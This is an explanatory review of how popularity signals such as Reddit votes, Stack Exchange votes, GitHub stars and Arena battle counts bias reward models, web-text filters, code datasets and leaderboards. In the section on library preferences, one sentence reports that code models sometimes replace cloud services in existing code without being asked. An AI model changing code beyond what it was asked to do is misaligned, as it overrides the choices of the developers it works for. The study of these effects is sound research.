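*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tested reward models trained on four SHP forums by putting short phrases in front of the answers. In one case, adding one phrase to the correct answers and another to the incorrect ones reduced the accuracy of a model based on Llama 2 7B to 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Models trained on HH-RLHF had a similar weakness, so Reddit's voting is probably not the cause. But a reward model can evidently do well on ordinary test pairs while relying on features that have nothing to do with helpfulness.

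A model could also reach high accuracy by recognising popular texts. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) trained a model to predict upvotes on jokes and stories, and warns that popular items have more copies on the web. The underlying language model may therefore have seen them in its initial training. SHP's posts are all from before 2023, so a newer model could have seen many of them too.

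Researchers also use these reward models as judges. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* measured how well its SHP-trained models matched human preferences by scoring them with SteamSHP-Large. If the training labels and the judge share a bias, a model that learns the bias will score higher even if it matches human preferences no better.

### The time rule tested on stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an ablation of SHP's time rule, which requires the preferred text to be the one posted later. It paired stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt on the forum WritingPrompts. It kept stories with at least 10 upvotes, required a gap in upvotes of at least 25%, and adopted the time rule. In 65% of the resulting pairs, the preferred story was also the longer one. Removing pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often left 43,827 pairs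 for training and 2,480 for testing.

To see what each step contributed, they trained the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on differently filtered data:

| Training pairs | Time rule | Length balanced | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 395,000 | no | no | 65% |
| 1.03 million | yes | no | 70% |
| 43,827 | yes | yes | higher than both |

The best model, based on the larger Llama 3.1 8B or a similar 8-billion-parameter version, reached 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not trained on these pairs, reached 73%.

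The five-point difference between the first two rows doesn't by itself show that the time rule helps. The two training sets also differ in size and in the minimum number of upvotes. More importantly, the test pairs follow the time rule too, so the earlier story always loses. A model trained without the rule may learn to prefer the traits of early stories. It would then score lower than one trained with the rule, even if the rule had only replaced a bias towards early stories with one towards late stories.

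Length may be such a trait. A longer story takes longer to write, so it will often go up later, and the time rule would then make longer stories win more often. Readers may also prefer longer stories, and the 65% figure is consistent with either explanation. The model trained without length balancing strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

Fein and colleagues ran one test that doesn't depend on Reddit votes. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, ranked the stories with their reward model, and asked 46 online workers to compare the top and bottom story for each prompt. The workers generally agreed with the model. This is good evidence that the model learned something about what readers like, but comparing only the top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories is an easy test that could miss a modest bias.

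Developers still use these pairs. *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training reward models with the help of human critiques, includes LitBench in both its training data and its tests.

### Answers on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange is the other big source of vote-based preference pairs. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied an extra training stage called preference model pre-training, in which a reward model learns from a large number of public votes before learning from a smaller set of direct human comparisons. The aim is to use fewer direct comparisons, which are expensive.

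*SHP-2* extends the time rule to Stack Exchange, with 4.8 million pairs from 70 Reddit forums and 59 Stack Exchange sites. Some Reddit comments in the released data have a score of 0, although the documentation sets a minimum of 2, and the ratio between scores of 1 and 0 is recorded as 1,000. A developer who keeps only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, as Stanford did for SteamSHP, would therefore treat a difference of one vote as a strong preference.

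For *WorldPM* (2025), the largest of these efforts, Wang, Lin and colleagues built about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers for the Qwen team at Alibaba. Each pair answered the same question, and they labelled the answer with more net votes as preferred. They don't appear to have considered when either answer was posted. They also counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote. In *The myopia of crowds*, accepted answers also tended to attract more votes, so acceptance may in effect count more than once.

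Before choosing Stack Exchange, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and tested it on outside benchmarks:

| Source of the pairs | Agreement with human votes on Arena | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 84.4% |

The Reddit model agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers only slightly more often than chance. That is well below SteamSHP's 72.8%, although the Reddit pairs here had no time rule and chatbot answers are quite different from Reddit comments. It is also unclear why Stack Exchange did better, because it has stricter moderation and more technical questions, and nobody measured exposure on any of the three sites.

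Wang and colleagues also grouped the Stack Exchange pairs by vote gap. Models trained on gaps of one or two votes did about as well on most benchmarks as models trained on gaps of 11 or more. If a bigger gap meant a much better answer, the pairs with big gaps should have had more reliable labels and produced better models. Large gaps may not have helped because they partly reflect how many people saw the question, or because small gaps on Stack Exchange are already fairly reliable. By contrast, Stanford found that Reddit pairs with a large score ratio gave better results, but it measured this on test pairs like SHP's own.

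Stack Exchange votes can improve a reward model. On a set of deliberately misleading answers, starting from WorldPM raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 62.5% to 74.9% when it was then fine-tuned on about 7,000 human comparisons. With about 800,000 comparisons, the gain was smaller, from 66.0% to 70.0%. Any bias from the votes would probably also shrink as developers add other data. The Qwen team also used WorldPM in its own training and reported gains of 4% to 8% on internal evaluations. These experiments measured the overall value of the votes. To measure the effect of unequal exposure, the team would have had to train a matching model on pairs of answers that equally many people had seen.

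## Reddit votes as a guide for filtering web text

Votes can also influence the much larger body of text that a language model learns from first, and a small number of votes can have a large effect.

OpenAI used Reddit votes to select training data for GPT-2 in 2019. The training set, WebText, consisted of web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's name for net votes. A post starts with a score of 1, so it needed only two more upvotes than downvotes. With a cut-off this low, whether a link passes depends mostly on how many people see the post. Suppose 5% of viewers upvote a link and nobody downvotes it. The link has a 26% chance of passing if 20 people see it, and is almost certain to pass if 200 do.

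WebText could include only pages that someone had posted on Reddit. In 2020, OpenAI used Reddit votes indirectly to help select a far larger set of pages for GPT-3, including ones nobody had voted on. It trained a classifier to distinguish pages like those in WebText, along with Wikipedia articles and books, from ordinary Common Crawl pages. It then used the classifier's scores to decide which Common Crawl pages to keep.

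### How the DCLM filter works

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a newer filter that uses Reddit comments instead of links. The project, DCLM for short, compares ways of choosing training text from 200 billion Common Crawl pages. After removing spam and near-duplicates, they filtered the rest as follows:

1. They took threads from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A thread qualified if the question had a score of at least 0, the best comment had a score of at least 5, and there were at least three comments.
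2. They joined each question to its top-scoring answer. If several answers tied, they took the longest.
3. They added 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and responses. This made 200,000 examples of good text, about half of them from Reddit.
4. For contrast, they drew 200,000 random pages from their own reproduction of RefinedWeb, a dataset of web pages that have already passed some basic filters.
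5. They trained fastText, a small and fast text classifier, to tell the two groups apart. They then scored every page with it and kept the top 10%.

The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 38 million for each Reddit thread among the examples.

FastText is simple enough to write down. It gives every word, and in this case every pair of neighbouring words, a weight $w_i$. For a page with $n$ words and pairs, the probability $P$ that it belongs with the good examples follows from the average weight:

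$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

The classifier gives a page a high score if the page's vocabulary resembles that of the ELI5 answers and the synthetic instructions. It has no information about votes on the pages it scores, and most of those pages never received votes.

Step 2 takes the top-scoring answer regardless of when it was posted. Unlike the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, it has no rule to offset the head start of early comments. If early answers on ELI5 differ in style from late ones, the classifier will learn to treat some of the early answers' style as a sign of quality.

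This bias is probably small, because the votes may have little influence on the classifier. Its training set contains top-scoring answers and ordinary web pages, but no low-scoring answers. Anything that sets Reddit explanations apart from the rest of the web therefore counts as quality, whether or not voters care about it. Suppose a phrase appears in 6% of top-scoring answers, 5% of other answers and 1% of web pages. It is six times as common in the chosen answers as on the web, but it would still be about five times as common if the builders had picked answers at random. Such a classifier weighs evidence on a roughly logarithmic scale, on which votes account for only a tenth of the difference (ln 6 is 1.79 and ln 5 is 1.61).

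Votes also affect which threads qualify. A comment needs at least four more upvotes than downvotes to reach a score of 5, which is hard in a thread that few people see. The examples will therefore come disproportionately from questions that many people saw, and the classifier could learn to favor the subjects of those questions.

### Two sets of voted text, opposite results

To test the filter, Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in how their training pages were filtered. One alternative set of good examples was OpenWebText2, a public recreation of WebText. Their Core score averages 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%.

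| Examples of good text | Pages kept | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no classifier) | all | 38.3 | 25.4% |
| OpenWebText2 | top 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |
| Wikipedia | top 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2, Wikipedia and books | top 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| ELI5 and OpenHermes | top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| ELI5 and OpenHermes | top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| ELI5 and OpenHermes | top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |

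The combination of ELI5 and OpenHermes beat the mix modelled on GPT-3's filter by 3.5 points on Core and beat using no classifier by 2.7 points. With a better learning rate, the benefit over no classifier grew to 4.4 points on Core and was almost 13 points on MMLU (38.3% versus 25.5%).

OpenWebText2 and ELI5 were both selected using Reddit votes, yet filtering with OpenWebText2 gave a worse Core score than using no classifier. This suggests that approval by Reddit voters isn't enough to make a text a good example, and that what people were voting on also matters. OpenWebText2 contains web pages of all sorts, which may be hard for a simple classifier to tell from other web pages, while the ELI5 examples are all questions with explanations.

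The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on OpenHermes alone or on ELI5 alone, so it doesn't show how much the ELI5 examples add. The whole gain could come from the synthetic instructions in OpenHermes. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between runs, so gaps of about a point in the table may be due to chance.

They also tried a more direct measure of popularity, PageRank, which scores a website by the links that point to it and gives more weight to links from well-linked sites. Training a smaller model of 1.4 billion parameters on the top fifth of pages by PageRank gave a Core score of 26.1, compared with 27.8 for a random sample of all the pages. None of the other fifths beat the random sample either. In the same size class, the filter based on ELI5 and OpenHermes reached 30.2.

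### Higher scores and better text

A higher benchmark score may not show that ELI5's voters recognise good writing. The examples from ELI5 and OpenHermes are questions with answers or instructions with responses, and many of the benchmarks consist of questions, so a filter that favours this form gives a model more practice at something close to the test. The filter could have had the same effect if its builders had chosen the answers at random.

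Li and colleagues also found that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what people consider good text. They asked 16 AI students and professors to mark about 500 random pages as good or bad for training a language model, with instructions that pointed them to the benchmark tasks. Three people judged each page, and individual judges agreed with each other 71% of the time.

The researchers checked how well various filters matched the majority's opinion, measured by the chance that a filter scores a random good page above a random bad one. This chance was about 82% for a filter that asks a language model whether a page is suitable, and about 73% for both the best and the worst of the fastText filters. Yet the model trained with the filter that matched people best had a Core score of 28.5, while models trained with several of the fastText filters scored above 31. A gain on Core is therefore weak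 evidence about human judgements of quality, including those of Reddit voters.

Another possible explanation is that the filter lets in copies of the test questions. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, hid 35 benchmark questions with their solutions among 99,965 ordinary web pages and ranked them all with four quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every hidden question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. The researchers attribute this to the classifier's training on solved questions. Their own classifier, trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, did not noticeably favour the benchmark questions.

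If a test question has leaked onto the web and a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages, the question becomes about 20 times as common in the training data. With DCLM's cut-off of 10%, the factor is about 10. The effect may already be visible in OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers filtered web text with the DCLM classifier. Godey and colleagues found the exact text of 24% of MMLU's questions in its training data, compared with 1% for its predecessor, which used a different filter. (Some of these matches are false alarms, because a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear anywhere.)

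Leaked questions probably don't explain most of DCLM's gain. Li and colleagues searched their data for pages that contained an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text and trained a new model. It scored 52.7% on MMLU, up from 51.8%. Exact matching misses reworded or reformatted copies, so leaks may still have helped. But a general preference for explanations and solved problems seems a more likely cause than memorised answers.

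### What the classifier keeps and what it drops

If votes had taught the classifier to recognise quality in general, it should mostly agree with other good filters. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, compared it with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which learned from a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. On one snapshot of Common Crawl, the two classifiers selected 11.4 million pages between them:

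| Selected by | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 1.15 million | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu only | 4.02 million | 35.4% |
| DCLM only | 6.18 million | 54.4% |

Only about 16% of the pages that the DCLM classifier selected also passed the FineWeb-Edu filter. Yet models with 8 billion parameters, trained on the two selections from a larger set of snapshots, scored almost the same on ten benchmarks, averaging 58.4 for DCLM and 59.0 for FineWeb-Edu. Evidently, many different ways of choosing a tenth of the web produce a decent model. A developer who relies on either filter alone discards millions of pages that the other one rates highly.

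Some of the discarded pages are good. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, trained a classifier with DCLM's recipe and looked at the pages with the most extreme scores. Many of those with a 0% probability of being good were well-formed texts resembling news articles, such as a list of companies' donations during the Covid-19 pandemic, while many with a 100% probability were meaningless strings of characters.

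They suggest that news is common among the ordinary web pages in the training set and rare among the good examples, so the classifier learned to treat the style of a news article as a sign of low quality. The meaningless strings score highly because OpenHermes contains a lot of code and mathematics, and a small classifier can't distinguish real code from characters that look like it. Under the formula above, a normal page's mix of high and low word weights pulls its average towards the middle, but a page that repeats a few highly weighted symbols keeps a high average. Seo and colleagues were promoting a rival filter and looked only at the extremes, so their examples don't show how often the classifier goes wrong.

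Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, measured a broader drawback. They compared the DCLM filter with a method that ignores quality and picks pages that differ as much as possible from those already chosen. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of web text and tested them on language tasks and on code. For code, they measured the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a program, so lower is better.

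| Web pages | Language tasks | Bits per byte of code |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40% by the DCLM classifier | 50.2% | 2.67 |
| 40% chosen for diversity | 48.9% | 2.56 |
| Random | 47.7% | 2.73 |

The DCLM filter was best for language, but its model was worse at code than the model trained on diverse pages. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Ma and colleagues replaced 30% of the web text with actual code. They describe this as a collapse in diversity that excludes code-related pages, which seems too strong because the filtered pages still gave better results on code than random ones. But the filter does concentrate the training data on certain kinds of text, and a developer who looks only at language benchmarks would miss the weaker code performance.

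### From one classifier to other datasets

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues described the DCLM classifier as widely used for filtering Common Crawl. The classifier helped select pages for DCLM-Baseline and at least three other datasets: Nemotron-CC, the OLMo 2 training data, and Zyda-2, which combines DCLM-Baseline with several other collections.

The influence of the ELI5 examples extends furthest in Nemotron-CC. Su and colleagues scored each page with three classifiers, including DCLM's, and used the highest score, so a page could enter the top group on the DCLM classifier's score alone. They then had a language model turn the high-scoring pages into summaries, lists of facts and question-and-answer pairs, which added about 1.5 trillion synthetic tokens. Votes on ELI5 therefore affected which answers became examples, which web pages resembled those examples, and which of those pages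 a language model rewrote.

The classifier could also create its own feedback loop. Li and colleagues left out web pages from 2023 onwards to avoid text written by language models. But about half of their examples of good text are synthetic, so the classifier may well favour pages that read like a chatbot's answers. Su and colleagues applied it to web pages collected as late as mid-2024, when text written by language models was already spreading. Neither group reports whether the classifier gives such text higher scores.

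None of these researchers examined whether the concentration of votes on ELI5 affected the behaviour of a trained model. They do not report how unequally votes or views were distributed among the answers, or what would have changed with different answers from the same threads. A first test would not require training a language model. A developer could train one classifier on the top-scoring answers and an otherwise identical one on random answers from the same threads, then count how many web pages pass one filter but not the other. If the two sets of pages were nearly identical, the votes within threads would hardly matter. If they differed a lot, it would be worth training a language model on each set and adding a third classifier trained on answers chosen with a correction for posting time.

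## GitHub stars as a filter for code

Programmers on GitHub keep each project in a repository, which any user can star. Requiring a minimum number of stars is a simple rule, so it is easy to test with an ablation, an experiment that trains otherwise matching models with and without one ingredient. Two groups did this, and the star filter made both groups' models worse. The DCLM filter, which learned partly from Reddit votes, was instead associated with better benchmark scores.

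### What a star records

Developers star GitHub repositories both to show that they like them and to bookmark them. Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, asked 791 developers why they had starred a particular repository. About 53% liked it, 51% wanted to find it again, and 37% had used it or were using it (some gave more than one reason). Many stars therefore come from people who have not tried the code.

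Stars also increase exposure. According to GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars*, many of the site's rankings depend on star counts, and its Explore page uses them to show popular repositories. Shen and Sood (2026) add in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* that when a user stars a repository, it appears in their followers' news feeds and is more likely to reach GitHub's Trending page. In Borges and Valente's survey, 73% of developers consider the star count before using or contributing to a project. GitHub doesn't readily show how many people visited a repository, so a dataset builder can't divide stars by views.

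Some evidence suggests that stars bring more stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found that if a repository gained 1% more genuine stars in one month, it gained about 0.36% more in the next. A popularity feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would a project that was improving for several months. The repositories were also unusual because they had apparently received fake stars.

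Stars are still an obvious filter because they are public and a builder can use them without reading any code. A project that people liked or used also seems more likely to contain good code than one that nobody noticed. For this reason, the Pile, a text dataset from 2020, and PolyCoder, a code model from 2022, were both built using stars as a filter.

### Training with and without the filter

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption for BigCode, an open collaboration that develops language models for code. They started with about 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript, after removing near-duplicates and files that failed basic checks. Keeping only files from repositories with at least 5 stars left about 83 GB. More than 40% of the files had no stars at all, and a minimum of 10 stars would have removed only another 5% of the data.

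They trained one 1.1-billion-parameter model on each dataset, both for 118 billion tokens. The models then wrote short functions from descriptions, and hidden tests checked whether the functions worked. The problems came from two Python benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and from translations of them into the other two languages. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt works, and pass@100 is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts does.

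| Benchmark and language | Pass@1, all files | Pass@1, 5+ stars | Pass@100, all files | Pass@100, 5+ stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Java | 10% | 8% | 35% | 30% |
| HumanEval, JavaScript | 12% | 8% | 33% | 30% |
| HumanEval, Python | 12% | 10% | 36% | 31% |
| MBPP, Java | 23% | 18% | 54% | 49% |
| MBPP, JavaScript | 25% | 19% | 64% | 59% |
| MBPP, Python | 27% | 24% | 67% | 63% |

The star-filtered model did worse in every row. Its accuracy at filling in a missing line of code was also lower, by 10 points for Java, 4 for JavaScript and 5 for Python. All these scores come from the same two models, so one unlucky training run could have lowered all of the star-filtered model's scores. But the researchers tried three other filters, and none reduced any pass@100 score by more than two points.

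The mix of languages doesn't explain the drop. Python made up 28% of the full dataset and 32% of the starred one, and Java's share rose from 41% to 43%. Only JavaScript's share fell, from 31% to 25%. If the models were trained on the languages in these proportions, the star-filtered model did worse at Python and Java despite training on more of both.

The model trained on starred projects did slightly better at one task, describing what a Python function does. It scored 18.04 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference description from 0 to 100, against 17.67 for the model trained on all files. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to the extra Python in its training data. Results from their other filters fit that explanation fairly well. Training on a dataset with 30% Python gave 17.81, and training on two with just under 29% gave about 17.65. However, the 30% dataset was filtered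 for well-commented code, so better documentation could also have helped, and starred projects may be better documented too.

*OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with two 1.5-billion-parameter models and the same 5-star minimum. The model trained on unfiltered code again did better, even though the star-filtered model had the lower training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its own training data.

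The two models were predicting different code, so the lower loss is not necessarily a good sign. Huang and colleagues assume that the starred code was better but less varied, which would make it easier to predict and leave the model less prepared for other code. They also plotted the files by similarity and found that the filter had clearly changed the distribution, which they interpret as a loss of diversity.

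### Too little code, or the wrong code?

The simplest explanation for the worse results is that the starred dataset was too small. Both SantaCoder models trained on the same number of tokens, so the star-filtered one made 3.2 times as many passes over its data. At a rough guess of three bytes per token of code, that means about 4.3 passes instead of 1.3. A model probably learns less from a file it has already seen than from a new one.

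Ben Allal and colleagues argue that dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because the HumanEval scores diverged early in training. This is a good argument if the gap opened before the star-filtered model started repeating files. At three bytes per token, repetition would have started after about 28 billion tokens, almost a quarter of the total.

Two of BigCode's other results also make repetition a less likely cause. Stricter removal of near-duplicates shrank the dataset by a fifth, yet pass@100 rose in all three languages on both benchmarks. BigCode then trained its final model for twice as long on a filtered dataset, which it went through at least three times by the same rough estimate, and the coding scores improved a lot. This shows that repeated code can still be useful, though new code might have been more useful. However, both datasets were much larger than the starred one.

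Reduced variety fits these results better, because a star filter can remove whole kinds of programs, while removing near-duplicates takes out little that is distinctive. For example, students' solutions to exercises probably get few stars, but they resemble the short problems in HumanEval. Huang and colleagues found plenty of well-structured code with useful algorithms, apparently among the files the filter removed, but they did not show that reduced variety caused the lower scores. The lower training loss is ambiguous too, because code is also easier to predict if it is cleaner or if the model has seen the same files before. Testing both models on the same set of new files, some from starred repositories and some not, would be more informative.

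Stars may also reflect fame more than the quality of the code. Borges and Valente conclude that active promotion, particularly on social media, is very important for gaining stars. Age seems to matter less, at least among well-known projects. *Understanding the Factors that Impact the Popularity of GitHub Repositories* (2016) reports no correlation between stars and age. Apple's programming language Swift had 28,105 stars after five months, while a project called Chronic had 2,440 after more than eight years. The study covered highly starred repositories, but age may well matter around a cut-off of 5 stars, because a week-old project has had little time to collect any.

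If stars reflected only fame and not the content of the code, the starred files would amount to a random sample. That would explain why the filter didn't help, but the filter could then have hurt the model only by shrinking the dataset. If the early gap in SantaCoder's scores is real, starred code must differ from other code in some way that matters for these benchmarks.

Neither group trained a third model on a random 83 GB of the full dataset for the same number of tokens, which would separate the effect of dataset size from that of selecting by stars. If this model did as badly as the star-filtered one, the smaller amount of data would explain the poor results. If it did as well as the model trained on everything, the problem would be the files selected by stars, though it would still be unclear whether they lacked variety or were worse in some other way.

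Nearly 75% of the files Huang and colleagues collected were exact copies of other files. From each set of identical files, they keep the copy with the most stars and the latest update. This use of stars is more limited and safer than filtering code by popularity, because the text is the same whichever copy they keep.

### Bought stars

People can also buy stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories at about the same time. They identified 6 million suspected fake stars out of 326 million, or just under 2%. But fake stars were much more common among rising projects. About 17% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024 showed signs of a fake-star campaign.

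Most of these repositories would not stay online long enough to have much effect on a training dataset. About 90% of the 18,617 that He and colleagues linked to campaigns had disappeared by January 2025. Judging by the repositories' names, many offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, probably as a cover for malware. Many of those still online were AI or blockchain projects.

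An experiment by Shen and Sood shows how easily a repository can pass a star filter. They took 622 new Python packages and randomly chose 100 to receive stars from people they knew. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of these packages. The median package in the treated groups went from 0 stars to between 20 and 65, well above a minimum of 5, although its code was no better. Three months later, they could not detect any effect on downloads or other repository activity.

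This suggests that herding is weaker here than in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment with comments, where one fake up-vote noticeably changed the next person's vote. Developers may be more careful because a bad package can break their software. But the GitHub experiment was too small to detect subtle effects, and it mainly tested the effect of the visible star count, because the added stars were too few to put a package on the Trending page. In observational data, He and colleagues found that a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more genuine stars the next month, but the association turned negative after two months.

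Fake stars probably contributed little to the poor results of star filtering in SantaCoder and OpenCoder. The surge in fake stars came in 2024, after BigCode had finished its experiments and after OpenCoder's GitHub data ends. Fake stars are a bigger problem for anyone who builds a star filter now. The detector from He and colleagues would catch only some of them, because it ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, and a repository needs only five stars to pass the filter.

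### Do code models overuse popular libraries?

If starred projects tend to use the same few libraries (packages of ready-made code), a model trained on them might use those libraries even where they are unnecessary. Coding benchmarks would miss this effect.

Code models seem to favor established libraries. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library, without naming one. The reference solutions to 305 of the tasks did not use NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, but models used it in 192 of those tasks. They used pandas, an established library for handling tables, in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer alternative that was gaining stars twice as fast. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may choose differently.

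These preferences don't simply follow stars. When the researchers asked for distributed computing projects, which spread work across several machines, the models used the Dask library in 52% of responses and Ray in 16%, although Ray had more stars and was gaining them faster. The amount of existing code that uses each library may matter more. Twist and colleagues suggest training data and later fine-tuning as possible causes, but tested neither. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) reports that models also favour particular cloud companies and sometimes replace services in existing code without being asked.

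None of this shows that star filters cause the overuse of popular libraries. A 5-star minimum filters projects by their own stars, not by the stars of the libraries they use, such as pandas or Polars. The SantaCoder and OpenCoder experiments measured whether the models' code worked, not which libraries it used. BigCode released its models, so someone could test this by having the star-filtered and unfiltered models write the same programs and counting the libraries each one uses.

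In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that the model DeepSeek-V3 solved about 80% of 3,011 problems on the first attempt in Python but only 21% in Racket, a niche language. They suspect a feedback loop in which developers prefer languages that AI handles well, and so produce more training data in those languages. Their experiment measured only how well models did in each language, and they acknowledge that it can't separate the influence of AI from existing differences in popularity.

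In real projects, library use looks more varied. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes that AI agents proposed on GitHub and counted 3,988 different external libraries, whereas each model in the study of Python tasks used fewer than 40. But the agents added a new library to a project in only 1.3% of the changes, so much of the variety probably reflects choices the projects' developers had already made. The sample included only repositories with more than 100 stars, so it may not show what agents do in less popular projects.

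## Arena, where exposure decides which developers receive votes

Arena is a site where people compare chatbots and vote on the AI models. A model's exposure is the number of battles, or head-to-head comparisons, in which it appears. Each battle can give the model's developer a user's prompt and a vote on the model's answer, and the developer can train on both.

The research organisation LMSYS and UC Berkeley launched the site as Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations and had over 10 million monthly users.

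### How a battle becomes a score

A visitor writes a prompt, Arena picks two models to answer it, and the answers appear side by side without the models' names. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Arena reveals the names only after the vote. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of battles against it.

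These votes avoid two problems with Reddit scores. Visitors can't copy other people's votes because they can't see them, and the two answers get equal exposure because the same person reads both. But Arena, rather than the visitor, chooses the models in each battle, so votes affect how often a model appears only if Arena takes them into account.

LMArena (2025) said in April 2025 that it showed the best models and new models more often because users wanted frequent access to them. Two months later, it again listed "top-voted models" among those it showed more often.

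### From a high rank to more data

More exposure doesn't directly raise a model's score. A Reddit comment collects more upvotes when more people see it, but an Arena score depends on the share of battles a model wins and on its opponents. Extra battles only make the score more precise, so a model that was lucky at first will tend to fall back. For a popularity feedback loop to work here, it has to pass through training:

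| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A high rank brings more battles | LMArena confirmed this in 2025 |
| More battles bring the developer more data | Follows from how the site works and from its sharing policy |
| The developer trains on the data | Inferred, though LMArena shares data for this purpose |
| The next model ranks higher as a result | Inferred from one experiment with an AI judge |

A developer that runs a model on its own servers necessarily receives every prompt the model answers, but it receives votes only if Arena shares them. Under a policy from LMSYS (2024), a company testing an unreleased model could receive up to 20% of the votes, and any developer could request early access to some of the conversations that included its models. LMSYS planned to publish the same data later, so in principle developers' access was early but not exclusive.

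Suppose one developer's models appear in 100,000 battles and another's in 10,000. If each developer runs its models on its own servers and receives a fifth of the votes from its battles, the first gets 100,000 prompts and 20,000 votes, and the second gets 10,000 prompts and 2,000 votes. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers may get only the sampled votes and their prompts.

### How unequal the exposure was

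*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 developers. Eight of the 13 authors had a stake in the findings because they worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere competes on Arena. The team began the study after noticing that Aya Expanse, a Cohere model, seemed to appear less often than proprietary models. Another author worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Allen AI), whose models also had little exposure. The paper discloses Cohere's submissions, and readers can compare some of its figures with Arena's own.

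"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated each developer's share of the data from battle counts on the public leaderboard between January 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while an even split among 42 developers would give each 2.4%. Since every battle has two models, OpenAI's models could have taken part in as many as 41% of battles. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the data, while Allen AI, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley together had less than 1%.

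The difference between types of model is smaller if one allows for how many models there were. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download, and Singh and colleagues count those with the most permissive licences separately as open-source:

| Type of model | Number of models | Share of data | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | about 120 | 61.4% | 0.51% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
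| Open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

The average proprietary model therefore had about 1.4 times the exposure of an open-weight model and 2.4 times that of an open-source one. Large developers also gained from having many models on the site. The estimate probably misses many battles with unreleased models, and counting them would mostly raise the shares of large companies.

Arena replied that open models made up 40.9%, and that a figure of 8.8% for open-source models left out open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%, so most of this disagreement is about which models to call "open". The 40.9% and 38.6% may not measure quite the same thing, because Arena also described its figure as the share of battles that involved an open model, while Singh and colleagues counted both models in each battle.

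Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They calculated the share of a day's battles that included a given model, and took the highest value for each developer. This peak share was 34% for OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for the startup Reka. With 50 models in rotation, equal sampling would put each model in 4% of battles.

The 34% peaks come from small samples. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 battles on one day, which gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and a Google model codenamed "enigma" appeared in 52 of 152. The peaks also overstate the usual rates because they come from each developer's highest day.

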